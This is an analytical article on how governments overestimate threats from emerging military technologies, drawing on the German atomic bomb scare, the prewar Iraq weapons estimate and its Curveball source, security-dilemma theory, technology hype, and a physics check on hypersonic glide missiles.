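# Exaggerated Threats from New Technologies in Security Decisions

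## What counts as an exaggerated threat

Governments often have to judge what a new weapon will let a rival do before anyone has seen it work, and sometimes they overestimate the danger. In a well-known case from June 1942, Arthur Compton, the physicist who headed the University of Chicago's part of the American atomic programme, warned that German atomic bombs might start falling in 1943, a year before the United States expected to have its own. Fear of a German bomb was a large part of why the American programme moved from research into production that summer. Germany was not close to having one. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, recounts that at almost the same time the Germans concluded that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare and stopped giving the work priority. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the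 ALSOS Mission*, German physicists were still trying to get a reactor to sustain a chain reaction when Germany surrendered in May 1945. The Americans had done this in December 1942.

An exaggerated threat is a danger that someone judges larger or more likely than the evidence available at the time warrants. Threat inflation is the process, deliberate or not, that makes a danger look greater than the evidence supports. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, uses "threat inflation" more narrowly, only for officials who knowingly exaggerate. Rosenberg distinguishes it from honest misjudgement and from "threat emphasis", where a politician sincerely believes the danger is enormous and appeals to fear to get something done. Outsiders find these hard to tell apart because the difference lies in what the speaker privately believes. The distinction matters for assigning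 blame, but it matters less to a rival, who faces the same new missiles whatever the speaker believed.

### The four parts of a threat estimate

Intelligence agencies have long assessed threats by putting an estimate of a rival's capability together with an estimate of its intent. When the technology is new, capability splits into two questions, because nobody yet knows whether the thing works. And even a working weapon in hostile hands does limited harm to a target that can withstand it. A threat estimate therefore combines four judgements:

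- what the technology can do
- whether the rival has it
- whether the rival means to use it
- how vulnerable the target is

The threat is roughly the product of these four judgements, so it is zero if any one of them is zero, and modest errors compound. Suppose the evidence supports a 40 percent chance on each judgement, given the ones before it, and an anxious analyst puts each at 60 percent. The overall chance should then be about 2.6 percent (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), but the analyst's figure is about 13 percent, five times as high, even though no single judgement looks outlandish. Real estimates are rarely this explicit, which makes the compounding harder to notice.

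Fears of a German atomic bomb were wrong about whether Germany had the weapon, but the technology worked, as the United States proved in 1945. Compton had no access to intelligence on German work and assumed that German physicists knew what American physicists knew. Wellerstein notes that they did, but that they judged building a bomb to be harder and riskier than the Americans did.

The Soviet Union had lasers at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, but Americans disagreed about what they could do. In 1984 the Pentagon published a description of the site based on satellite photographs, and it once described a laser there as an operable anti-satellite weapon. The site then featured in the campaign for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's programme to build defences against ballistic missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans Tour Soviet Military Laser Complex* reported that American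 legislators and scientists visited in 1989 and concluded that the laser was probably too weak to damage American satellites. Pentagon analysts reviewed the visitors' videotape and kept their estimate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989). The visit was good evidence about the lasers on show but weaker evidence about the Soviet programme as a whole. Benford (2014), in *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, objects that the Soviet Union had worked on missile defence since the 1950s, and that two years passed between the proposal for a visit and the visit, long enough to remove equipment.

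Intent is even harder to observe. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, gives the example of a government that finds intruders in the computer networks of its nuclear command. The government may have no way of knowing whether the intruders are collecting information, trying to weaken its conventional forces during a conventional war, or preparing to disable its nuclear forces ahead of a first strike.

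Whether a new weapon makes a country more vulnerable depends on what its rival can already do. Chyba asks under what circumstances hypersonic glide vehicles, which seem to cut warning time drastically, would leave less warning than a submarine-launched warhead. A rocket boosts these vehicles into the upper atmosphere, and they then manoeuvre towards their targets at more than five times the speed of sound. But a warhead from an American submarine 4,000 kilometres away needs only fourteen minutes to arrive, according to a calculation Chyba cites.

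### Wrong in hindsight, reasonable when made

An estimate can turn out wrong without having been exaggerated. Whether it was exaggerated depends on the evidence its makers had. Wellerstein argues that, up to 1942, American fears of a German bomb were arguably warranted because the two countries were in similar positions. Compton had an interest in the matter, since the fear strengthened the case for speeding up the programme Compton worked on. That interest is a reason to check Compton's reasoning, but it was reasonable at the time.

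By the end of 1943, new evidence had led British intelligence to conclude that the German atomic bomb programme was making no real progress. The British had a spy inside a German scientific publishing house, could account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading atomic physicist, and saw no sign of the industrial plant that a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely but would not accept this as final. The Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes him as reasoning that, without positive knowledge to the contrary, the United States had to assume that Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of German industry.

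Groves had a point, because it is nearly impossible to prove that something does not exist. But people can insure against a catastrophe without believing it is likely, and they exaggerate when their wish for insurance leads them to state higher odds. In February 1944, a month after Groves's memo, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". Given the intelligence Britain and the United States had at the time, "probably" looks too strong. By June, Stimson was talking about the race in the past tense.

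The American estimate that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which preceded the 2003 invasion, went wrong in a similar way. The political scientist Robert Jervis studied the failure and judged that the analysts' reading of Saddam Hussein was false but more plausible than the alternatives. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a Hudson Institute review of Jervis's book, describes the real failure as the certainty with which the agencies presented their view. On that account, the estimate's confidence was more exaggerated than its content.

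Such cases are hard to judge fairly once the outcome is known. According to the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, hindsight bias leads critics to overrate how well they would have done and to understate how ambiguous the information was. The bias also makes people judge estimates that were too low more harshly than they should. American intelligence, scientists and political leaders agreed that the Soviet Union would probably not have an atomic bomb before 1953, and according to Houghton they were wrong by almost four years. An alarmist who predicted 1949 on a hunch would still have been exaggerating the threat, even though the date was correct.

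### Why emerging technologies are hard to judge

In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal roundtable on nuclear stability, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) use Chyba's definition of emerging technologies as those that are militarily useful but not yet widely fielded. Chyba adds that because no military has yet openly deployed them on a significant scale, their effects on stability lie mostly in the future. Which technologies qualify is partly a matter of choice. Chyba includes cyber weapons, although states have reportedly used them, because their greatest potential effects in war remain undemonstrated, but excludes the American system of ground-based missile interceptors because it is already in place.

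The most obvious difficulty is the lack of a combat record. Tracy observes in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* that weapons spend long years in development and comparatively short periods in war, and little happens during development to contradict a forecast. Meanwhile, the people promoting a technology need attention and money, which gives them a reason to promise a lot. This is one source of technology hype, or public expectations that exceed what a technology can do. Tracy examined four Russian weapons that debuted in the war in Ukraine and found that none performed as expected, with some doing worse than forecast and others better.

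Even a device that everyone can inspect may have unclear military effects. Britain's navy introduced the aircraft carrier in 1917 and long treated it as a scout for the battleships. According to Chyba, Japan and the United States saw that carriers could change naval warfare, and built and used them accordingly. An analyst who knew every technical detail of a carrier in 1920 would still have had to guess how navies would use it.

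Some technologies are much easier to keep secret than others. A country cannot develop a minimally credible defence against long-range missiles without flight tests, which rivals can watch. Satellites also helped settle the argument over the "missile gap", a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that many Americans feared around 1960 but that did not exist. Rivals cannot photograph or count software in the same way, so advances in cyber weapons, or in artificial intelligence that a government keeps to itself, may stay unknown to them until someone uses the technology, and perhaps even afterwards. Chyba expects governments that cannot see each other's progress to assume the worst about it. Artificial intelligence is also hard to assess because it is what Chyba calls an enabling technology rather than a weapon. It has uses across many areas of military practice, so there is no single performance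 figure to estimate.

### Strategic stability and the security dilemma

Whether an exaggerated estimate does harm depends on how governments respond, and the most serious consequences involve nuclear weapons. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A state that has it can wait in a crisis without losing its ability to retaliate. Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear weapons and the systems that command them, so a good enough counterforce ability would take away the enemy's second-strike capability.

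Strategic stability has no single agreed definition. Trinkunas and Lin describe it as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. Chyba divides it into crisis stability and arms race stability. Crisis stability holds when neither side in a crisis gains by striking first and the situation is robust against nuclear use through error, false information or a breakdown in command. Arms race stability holds when neither side has a strong incentive to enlarge its forces in response to the other.

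Missiles that carry several warheads, each able to hit a separate target, show how a weapon can damage crisis stability. Suppose two states each keep 100 missiles in fixed silos, with ten warheads on every missile. If it takes two warheads to destroy a silo, then 200 warheads, carried by 20 missiles, could destroy all 100 of the other side's missiles and their 1,000 warheads. The state that fires first would gain a large advantage, and both sides know it. The temptation to strike first largely goes away if the same missiles are on submarines that the enemy cannot find, though Chyba adds that the number of warheads may still frighten the other side.

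Fear of a rival's weapons can lead to two kinds of attack. A state makes a pre-emptive strike because it believes the enemy is about to attack, and a preventive strike because it expects the enemy to be stronger later. Pre-emption depends on a belief about the next few hours or days, while prevention depends on a forecast that may extend years ahead. Since the effects of an emerging technology lie in the future, exaggerated claims about it are best suited to arguing for preventive strikes. The invasion of Iraq was preventive, although the Bush administration spoke of pre-emption.

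Most responses to a feared weapon stop short of attack, but they can still make matters worse. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with household security, where bars on the windows alarm only burglars. A British navy large enough to protect British shipping, however, was also large enough to threaten other states' coasts, trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended.

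Jervis traces the security dilemma above all to the fear of being exploited, which exaggerated threats make worse. Suppose two states each most prefer that neither arms, followed by arming alone, both arming, and only the rival arming. Give these outcomes 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, purely for illustration, and let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above one half. If leaders come to believe that being the only side without a new weapon would be disastrous, and the worst outcome drops from 1 to −5, holding back is better only when *p* is above seven eighths. The threshold rises although neither state has become more aggressive, and it rises even if the weapon does not work. Leaders act on the vulnerability they feel, as Jervis puts it, which can differ from their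 actual vulnerability.

Leaders who do not understand the security dilemma tend to think that adding arms is the safe choice when in doubt, and they read a rival's alarm at those arms as proof of bad intent. Jervis also gives the opposite case of British leaders in the 1930s, who treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of how they understood the origins of the First World War, with terrible results.

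### From a false belief to a real danger

A mistaken estimate of a threat can create a real danger. A government acts on the estimate by building forces or changing its posture, meaning how its weapons are placed, how ready they are and who may order their use. Its rival sees the new forces but cannot see the fear that prompted them, and reacts. That reaction puts the first state, and often both, in more danger than before.

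Chyba gives an example that is still hypothetical. Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on road vehicles, because accurate American warheads could probably destroy most missiles in silos. A large swarm of satellites, with artificial intelligence sorting the images, might one day track those vehicles almost continuously. Tunnels, decoys and jamming could well defeat such a system, but Chyba thinks it would probably still be destabilising, because Moscow and Beijing would have to plan for the possibility that it worked. They might build more decoys, which would be stabilising because a first strike would be harder. They might also prepare to blind the satellites, which Washington could mistake for the start of a nuclear attack, or adopt launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. Trinkunas and Lin describe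 another likely response, pre-delegation, in which leaders authorise subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons in case an attack cuts communications. Michael Horowitz, in the same Texas National Security Review roundtable, expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be more likely to integrate artificial intelligence in dangerous ways.

It is uncertain how often events go through all four steps, and a rival that responds with decoys breaks the sequence. Trinkunas and Lin are pessimistic overall, but they acknowledge that hypersonic missiles, cyber operations and long-range precision strikes in the Ukraine war have so far not contributed to nuclear escalation.

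Fear of a German atomic bomb prompted the United States to start the Manhattan Project, which continued after that fear had faded. By late 1944 even the scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, seem to have realised that Germany would not be the target, but only one of them, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, left. The United States dropped the bombs on Japan, which had no atomic weapons. Four years later a different rival, the Soviet Union, tested its own bomb.

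## How inflated estimates are produced

In October 2002, less than six months before the invasion of Iraq, the American intelligence agencies gave their joint view of Iraq's weapons in a formal report called a National Intelligence Estimate. They judged that Iraq had biological weapons, could make more in laboratories mounted on vehicles, and was developing small drones, probably to spread biological agents. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the team that searched the country for these weapons, found no such laboratories. It found small drones, but no evidence that Iraq had designed them for biological attack.

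The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) and the *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a panel President Bush appointed, traced how the agencies went wrong. Although small drones and laboratories on trucks are not advanced technology, they posed the same problem as emerging technologies because the agencies had never seen them.

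### Large conclusions from thin evidence

Military planners often prepare for the worst case, which makes sense because forces that can cope with it can usually cope with something milder. But a worst case misleads people when nobody tells them how unlikely it is. The political scientist Benjamin Friedman gives an example in a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad. Someone warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches by telling true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies, and the beginner comes away overestimating the risk.

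A related mistake is to treat what a rival could do as what it plans to do. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that analysts presumed, without evidence, that if Iraq could do something to advance its weapons programmes, it would. The analysts' estimate gave even odds that smallpox was part of Iraq's biological weapons programme. The committee traced this figure to intelligence that Iraq could probably produce the virus. The CIA told the committee that it had no evidence Iraq had ever made smallpox into a weapon.

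The drones are a similar case. They had the range and payload to carry a biological agent, but no report the committee received indicated that Iraq meant to use them that way. The Air Force dissented in a footnote, arguing that biological attack was possible but other missions were more likely. The agencies also knew that Iraq had tried to buy mapping software covering the United States, and took this as a strong sign that it was considering drone attacks there. After the war, Iraqi officials said the software had come in a package with the autopilots they wanted, and the Iraq Survey Group accepted that they had not meant to buy it.

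Analysts may also assume that a rival thinks as they do, as Compton did about German physicists. When Iraq bought equipment through front companies, American analysts argued that a buyer with innocent purposes would have had no reason to hide. But Iraq used front companies for innocent goods too, because the United Nations often blocked purchases of goods with a possible weapons use, its procedures were slow, and hidden deals made it easier for Iraqi officials to take a cut.

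Estimates can also be inflated when analysts ignore the uncertainty in earlier steps of an argument. Suppose an argument for a conclusion has five steps, each 80 percent likely to be right if the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. An analyst who treats the first four as settled will report 80 percent, even if they estimated each step correctly. The conclusion could be true for other reasons, so its probability may be higher than 33 percent, but this argument alone does not justify 80 percent.

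Both inquiries call this "layering", and their clearest example concerns chemical weapons. Satellite photographs showed tanker trucks of a type that Iraq had used for chemical weapons in the 1980s. Analysts judged that the trucks were moving chemical weapons again, in enough shipments to show that Iraq's forces already had the weapons. From this they inferred that Iraq had added to its stockpile within the past year, and therefore that it had restarted production. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined one of the main sites and concluded that the activity there had been ordinary maintenance and logistics. The apparent increase in shipments may also have been at least partly an illusion, because it began in March 2002, when the United States started photographing suspected sites more often.

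The claims about biological weapons had a similar structure. The agencies judged that every key part of Iraq's programme was active and that most parts were larger than before the 1991 Gulf War. That judgement rested mainly on evidence about mobile laboratories, and most of that evidence came from an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany codenamed Curveball. He supplied about 100 reports on the laboratories, while two other sources supplied one each. The estimate also used a report from a fourth source, although the Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that this source was a fabricator. The estimate cited "multiple sensitive sources", so readers could not tell how much depended on Curveball.

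### Why the doubts did not count

Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new information into what they already believe. This can be reasonable, since nobody could interpret ambiguous reports without some theory of what is going on. He also argued that governments tend to see rivals as more unified and calculating than they are, and so mistake uncoordinated actions for parts of a plan.

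American analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq of hiding things, because they had discovered after the Gulf War that its nuclear programme was much further along than they had thought. The WMD Commission considered their starting hypothesis, that Iraq still had hidden weapons, reasonable, but found that it became a presumption that evidence could hardly change. For instance, satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts set this aside and speculated that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive them. A CIA memorandum also attributed the failure of United Nations inspectors to find the laboratories to concealment: "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

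A failed search for something cannot make it more likely to exist. Suppose analysts are 80 percent sure that Iraq has mobile laboratories, and that a search has a 50 percent chance of finding them if they exist. After one failed search the probability should fall to 67 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.6), and after three independent ones to 33 percent. If the laboratories are so well hidden that a search has only a 10 percent chance of finding them, one failure should lower the probability to 78 percent. Analysts who believed that Iraq was very good at hiding things could therefore reasonably give each failure little weight.

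Analysts also trusted Curveball because his accounts were detailed. Detail can make a story more convincing while making it less likely to be true, because every added detail is another thing that could be wrong. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension of relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although an invasion and a suspension together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

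Curveball's laboratories also came to look real in other ways. A CIA memorandum of December 2002 cited in his favour that American contractors had replicated his design and that it worked. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg later investigated this claim and concluded that apparently nobody had built even a mock-up. There were apparently only drawings, which Secretary of State Colin Powell showed to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. According to the National Security Archive, Powell also held up a vial of powder and said that this much of a biological weapon could kill thousands of people. The vial illustrated the danger of such a weapon but was not evidence that Iraq had one.

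When people dread an outcome enough, they give little weight to its probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid various risks (*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, 2001). The typical answer was $1 for a 1 percent chance of losing $20 and $18 for a 99 percent chance. For a painful electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10, so a risk 99 times as high raised the amount by less than half.

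Smallpox was frightening in 2002, when Americans were debating whether to vaccinate the population against a terrorist attack. The body of the intelligence estimate on Iraq warned that credible evidence on Iraqi smallpox was limited, but the summary left this warning out, partly to save space. A State Department analyst told Senate committee staff that the omission would "absolutely" have misled a policymaker who read only the summary.

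People also tend to be more confident than they are accurate. McDermott (2026) explains in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that forecasters improve when they make many predictions and quickly learn which were wrong. Weather forecasters therefore do well on tomorrow's rain and less well on hurricanes. Someone forecasting what an untried weapon will do in a war gets almost no feedback.

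People can be overconfident that a threat is small, so overconfidence does not explain why estimates err on the high side. According to a later Cato Institute essay, Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argue that many biases favour suspicion and hostility. But the same country's analysts underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 and overestimated it in 2002, so the direction of their errors must also depend on their recent experience and on what their institutions reward.

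### Who checks, and who gets the blame

Intelligence agencies get more blame for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm. If an official expects nine times as much blame for a miss, warning is the safer choice for that official whenever the threat is more than 10 percent likely. Warning at such low odds may be sensible, like Groves's caution about a German bomb, but it leads to exaggeration if those who hear the warning take it to mean the threat is probable. The Senate committee thought that criticism of the agencies for failing to detect the plot behind the 11 September 2001 attacks had probably strengthened their bias on Iraq.

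Large organisations can also pass along a bad report without anyone deciding to exaggerate. The German intelligence service questioned Curveball and would not let the Americans do so, saying at one point that he spoke no English. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. The Pentagon's human intelligence service, which distributed his reports, saw itself as a "conduit" and left it to analysts to judge whether he was telling the truth. Analysts could check only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible. They called him "credible" in the estimate, apparently meaning that his story was technically plausible, but a lay reader would have thought that they trusted him.

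In the autumn of 2002 a foreign intelligence officer told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball was "crazy" and might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", assuming that the agencies had plenty of other evidence. At a heated meeting that December, one of the division chief's subordinates argued that nobody should rely on Curveball, but a biological weapons analyst defended him and prevailed. The division chief recalled warning the CIA's deputy director shortly before Powell's speech, but the deputy director did not remember this. Powell, who was trying to remove doubtful material from the speech, did not hear about the concerns.

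The usual safeguards did little to help. The agencies wrote the estimate in a hurry, with a first draft on 23 September and approval on 1 October, and skipped outside review. The vice chairman of the council that oversaw the estimate told the Senate committee that outside experts would only have been an "amen chorus". That may well be true, since other countries' intelligence services also believed Iraq had such weapons. But the agencies also did not use red teams, groups whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. On the drones, the CIA had further information about the attempt to buy mapping software but did not share it with other agencies until well after the estimate came out.

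### Politics

Friedman thinks that scholars blame honest misperception too much for exaggerated threats, partly because they are flattered to think they can correct it. He argues that American leaders exaggerate threats mainly on purpose, to win support for policies they want for other reasons. A weapons programme that costs a billion dollars costs each American about three dollars, too little to make learning about missiles worthwhile. The same programme may matter a great deal to the military service that will operate the weapon and the town that will build it, so these groups are the ones that study the threat, testify about it and pay for research on it. They also hold much of the evidence, which is secret.

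Presidents could push back, but they have limited time and influence, so they usually accept a compromise with the agencies and Congress and then defend it with the agencies' arguments. Friedman adds that mistakes in US foreign policy rarely endanger Americans at home, so few people have a strong reason to correct them.

Friedman's theory also predicts that presidents will play threats down when they want to cut military spending, end a war or move money to a new priority. It predicts that agencies will exaggerate dangers that suit the forces they already have and neglect those that would require them to reorganise. An emerging technology might therefore get too much attention or too little, depending on whose budget it helps. Competition between agencies should also correct some exaggerations. In the case of the Iraqi drones, the Air Force objected but the other agencies outvoted it.

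In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, Chaim Kaufmann (2004) argues that open democratic debate, which in theory should expose weak claims, failed to do so when the Bush administration sold the Iraq war in 2002. This happened, he argues, because the administration controlled what intelligence the public saw, because people defer to presidents on foreign policy, and because the attacks of 2001 had created an atmosphere of crisis. The press, independent experts and the opposition party did not compensate for these problems. Jane Cramer attributes the opposition's weakness to what she calls militarised patriotism: many Democrats doubted the case for war but expected to suffer politically if they said so.

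A. Trevor Thrall and Cramer, as quoted in the later Cato Institute essay, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern "that goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". The word "attempt" means that this definition, like Rosenberg's, requires intent, so it excludes analysts who sincerely believed Curveball.

### Sellers, the press and technology hype

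Some people who supply intelligence have something to gain from it. One of the four sources on mobile laboratories, the fabricator, came to the Pentagon through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. Curveball wanted to settle in Germany. A CIA officer noticed that Curveball's reports had improved over time, and that he became less helpful once he had the equivalent of a green card.

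According to Friedman, weapons companies seldom do much to publicise threats themselves because their interest is obvious. Instead, they pay for studies by nominally independent experts, lobby Congress and spread jobs across many districts. Tracy points out that researchers can have a stake too, since the officials and companies that promote a new weapon often fund their work.

For new technologies, much of the selling takes the form of hype. Rossiter defines military technology hype as excessive expectations about a technology's near-term impact, so a hyped technology may still matter a great deal later. In *Quantum Technology Hype and National Security* (2022), Smith contrasts a "rational" view of hype, which focuses mainly on whether the claims are accurate, with a "performative" view, which focuses on what the claims bring about, such as funding or a change of policy. Smith takes the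 performative view. He theorizes that hype is common in national security, that its content is familiar from one technology to the next, and that it has significant consequences, although audiences vary in how far they accept it.

Smith tested the theory on quantum computers, communications and sensors. He found plenty of hype about all three and saw that acceptance in the national security community varied with familiarity. He concluded that important decisions appeared to follow. Engineers have to settle the separate question of whether quantum machines can do what their promoters promise. In a talk for the Cato Institute, Smith acknowledged that hype is not all bad, but warned that it can hide the gap between imagined and actual performance and distract people from less glamorous changes that matter more.

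Hype and threat inflation overlap, but each can occur without the other. A company that promises its own government an unbreakable communications network is hyping a technology without exaggerating any threat, and people can exaggerate the danger from an ordinary army without invoking a new technology. Hype can easily turn into threat inflation, because if a technology really would decide the next war, a rival getting it first would be disastrous. Smith also compares hype with securitisation, a theory about how leaders win acceptance for extraordinary measures by presenting an issue as a matter of survival.

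Sellers can take part in discussions of a threat, as they do in the quantum industry. As early as 2017, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, complained in *Quantum Technology & National Security* that "aggressive marketing" was making the subject hard to assess. In *The Quantum Stack and the Countdown to Q-Day* (Chehreh, Dulny and colleagues, 2026), the guests on a national security podcast discuss the race to the day when quantum computers can break widely used encryption. They come from IonQ, which builds quantum computers, and from the government contractors Booz Allen and GDIT. They know the subject well and may be right, but their employers would benefit if governments took the race seriously.

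Friedman argues that on security matters journalists mostly repeat officials rather than check their claims. Few journalists have the technical knowledge to evaluate a claim about a weapon, the evidence is often secret, and officials can cut off reporters who displease them. Alarming stories also sell better than cautious ones. Sceptical coverage tends to appear when officials disagree and start leaking.

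### The rival who bluffs

Sometimes the rival encourages the exaggeration to deter an attack or gain prestige. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles that his country did not have. The Belfer Center's *Busting Tech Hype* describes the research of Dominika Kunertova, who studies technology hype as a deliberate foreign policy strategy. She writes of "press-released" weapons and "status-faking" instruments, and argues that they may contribute to a security spiral driven by technology. Such bluffs are hard to challenge because the rival's boasts support the warnings of people who want to spend more on defence.

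Many people later thought Saddam Hussein had been bluffing before 2003. He told an FBI interrogator in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about what the United States would do. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, uses Iraqi records to argue that the bigger problem was Iraq's inability to make a truthful denial believable. Iraq had secretly destroyed its stocks of biological weapons in 1991, so it could not fully account for them later, and admitting more about its past programmes would have exposed earlier lies. Only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of these decisions. The two explanations are compatible, and under both, American analysts were assessing a government that really was hiding something.

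### Telling inflation from honest error

A serious objection to all these accounts is that people tend to diagnose threat inflation after a threat has failed to appear, or when they already oppose the policy that the threat supports. Friedman and the other Cato writers want the United States to use force less often, and they find inflated threats behind many of the policies they dislike. Thrall and Cramer's definition requires a "disinterested analysis" for comparison, but people who disagree about a war will also disagree about who is disinterested. Friedman concedes that inflation can be hard to distinguish from prudent warning, especially when the speaker's job is to warn.

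Using only evidence that existed at the time answers this objection. The Senate committee's staff tried to do this by finishing their review of the prewar material before considering what searchers had found in Iraq. They still concluded that most of the estimate's major judgements either overstated the underlying reports or lacked support in them. For example, in the committee's view, the reports justified concern that Iraq might have mobile laboratories, but not the certainty with which the agencies wrote about its biological weapons.

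Kaufmann suggests several signs of inflation that do not depend on hindsight. One is a claim more extreme than disinterested experts would consider plausible. Another is a series of worst-case judgements on largely unrelated questions, since honest analysts would sometimes underestimate the threat. He also looks for double standards in the use of evidence, and for circular arguments that treat a rival's weapons as proof of its hostility and its hostility as proof that it has weapons.

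The Iraq estimate shows some of these signs. The agencies overstated the threat from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and from drones, though they were right that Iraq had missiles with a longer range than the United Nations allowed. Analysts and collectors assumed that sources who denied that weapons existed were lying or ill-informed, and treated those who reported weapons as valuable. These signs are evidence of bias but not of dishonesty, because one sincere but mistaken belief, that Iraq was hiding an active programme, could have pushed all the judgements in the same direction.

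In some cases, there is evidence that people who inflated a threat knew it was smaller than they claimed. General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Berlin, warned in a 1948 cable that war could come with "dramatic suddenness". He admitted years later that his superiors had asked for the cable, although nothing in Soviet behaviour pointed to war. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, wrote that the administration had made its case for rearmament "clearer than truth".

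The evidence on whether political pressure changed analysts' judgements about Iraq is mixed. Both inquiries looked for such pressure and found no evidence that it had changed them. Paul Pillar, a senior CIA analyst at the time, disagrees. He believes the administration had already decided what to do and expected intelligence to support its decision. One CIA analyst told the Senate committee why the agency had not invited outside experts to its tests of aluminium tubes that Iraq had bought: "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". But the analyst was describing a rivalry with another department, not an order from the White House.

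The order of events can also help show whether policymakers influenced an estimate. Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift between earlier assessments and the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers had begun to influence the agencies unduly. On biological weapons, the shift began in 2000, under President Clinton, when the agencies raised their assessment because of Curveball. That December they still cautioned that they could not confirm Iraq had produced biological agents. By September 2002 the director of the CIA was telling senators "we know" that Iraq had mobile production units. The agencies were therefore alarmed before the Bush administration took office, but most of the certainty came afterward, with little new evidence to justify it.

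The CIA responded differently to contrary information about two of its claims. Between January and March 2003, its analysts retreated from the claim that Iraq wanted to use its drones to attack the United States, and by the eve of the invasion they were telling senior policymakers that this was an open question. They did not retreat from their claims about mobile laboratories. When troops found two suspicious trailers in the spring of 2003, the CIA presented them as probable biological weapons plants. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen, and the CIA withdrew Curveball's reports only in May 2004.

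German intelligence officials told Drogin and Goetz, who were reporting for the Los Angeles Times, that the Bush administration and the CIA had repeatedly exaggerated Curveball's claims. He had never said that he made biological weapons or saw anyone else make them. In 2008 a second report by the Senate committee compared U.S. officials' public statements with the intelligence they had received. It found that the statements about mobile laboratories matched that intelligence, so officials were largely repeating the agencies' exaggeration. It also found that the statements about drones did not convey how much the agencies disagreed.

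## Checking threat claims against physics and field results

Outsiders can often assess claims about emerging technologies better than American analysts could assess claims about Iraq's suspected laboratories, which they could not inspect before the invasion. Known physics limits every missile and sensor, whoever builds it, so outsiders can work out what would have to be true for a feared capability to exist, and then see how close anyone has come.

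### Hypersonic missiles

Many people fear that hypersonic missiles will be so fast and so hard to detect that a government under attack will have no time to decide how to respond. At intercontinental range, a glide vehicle would have to reach its target sooner than an ordinary ballistic missile or escape the satellites that watch for launches. Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, tested both ideas with a computer model based on the HTV-2, an experimental American glider.

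They put the glider and a ballistic warhead of the same weight on the same type of rocket, so that both left it at about the same speed. Ten minutes after launch, the glider is 3,100 kilometres from the launch site and 49 kilometres up, flying at 6.1 kilometres per second. From then on, the air slows it. A glider needs lift to stay up, and this one gets 2.6 units of lift for every unit of drag. In near-level flight it therefore loses speed at a rate of roughly

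(*g* − *v*²/*r*) ÷ 2.6

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *v* is the glider's speed and *r* is its distance from the centre of the Earth. The *v*²/*r* term is there because the Earth curves away beneath a fast vehicle, which then needs less lift. At 6 kilometres per second the glider loses about 1.6 metres per second every second, and at 3 kilometres per second it loses about 3.2. In Tracy and Wright's full model, a glider that starts at 6 kilometres per second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres.

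A ballistic warhead meets almost no drag because it spends most of its flight in space, but its most energy-efficient path climbs more than 1,000 kilometres above the Earth, so on that path it arrives a little later than the glider. On a flatter path, called a depressed trajectory, the warhead arrives first, and its lead grows with distance. By the simple formula above, the glider takes roughly 26 minutes to reach a target 8,100 kilometres away, nearly twice the 14 minutes that Chyba cites for a submarine's missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away.

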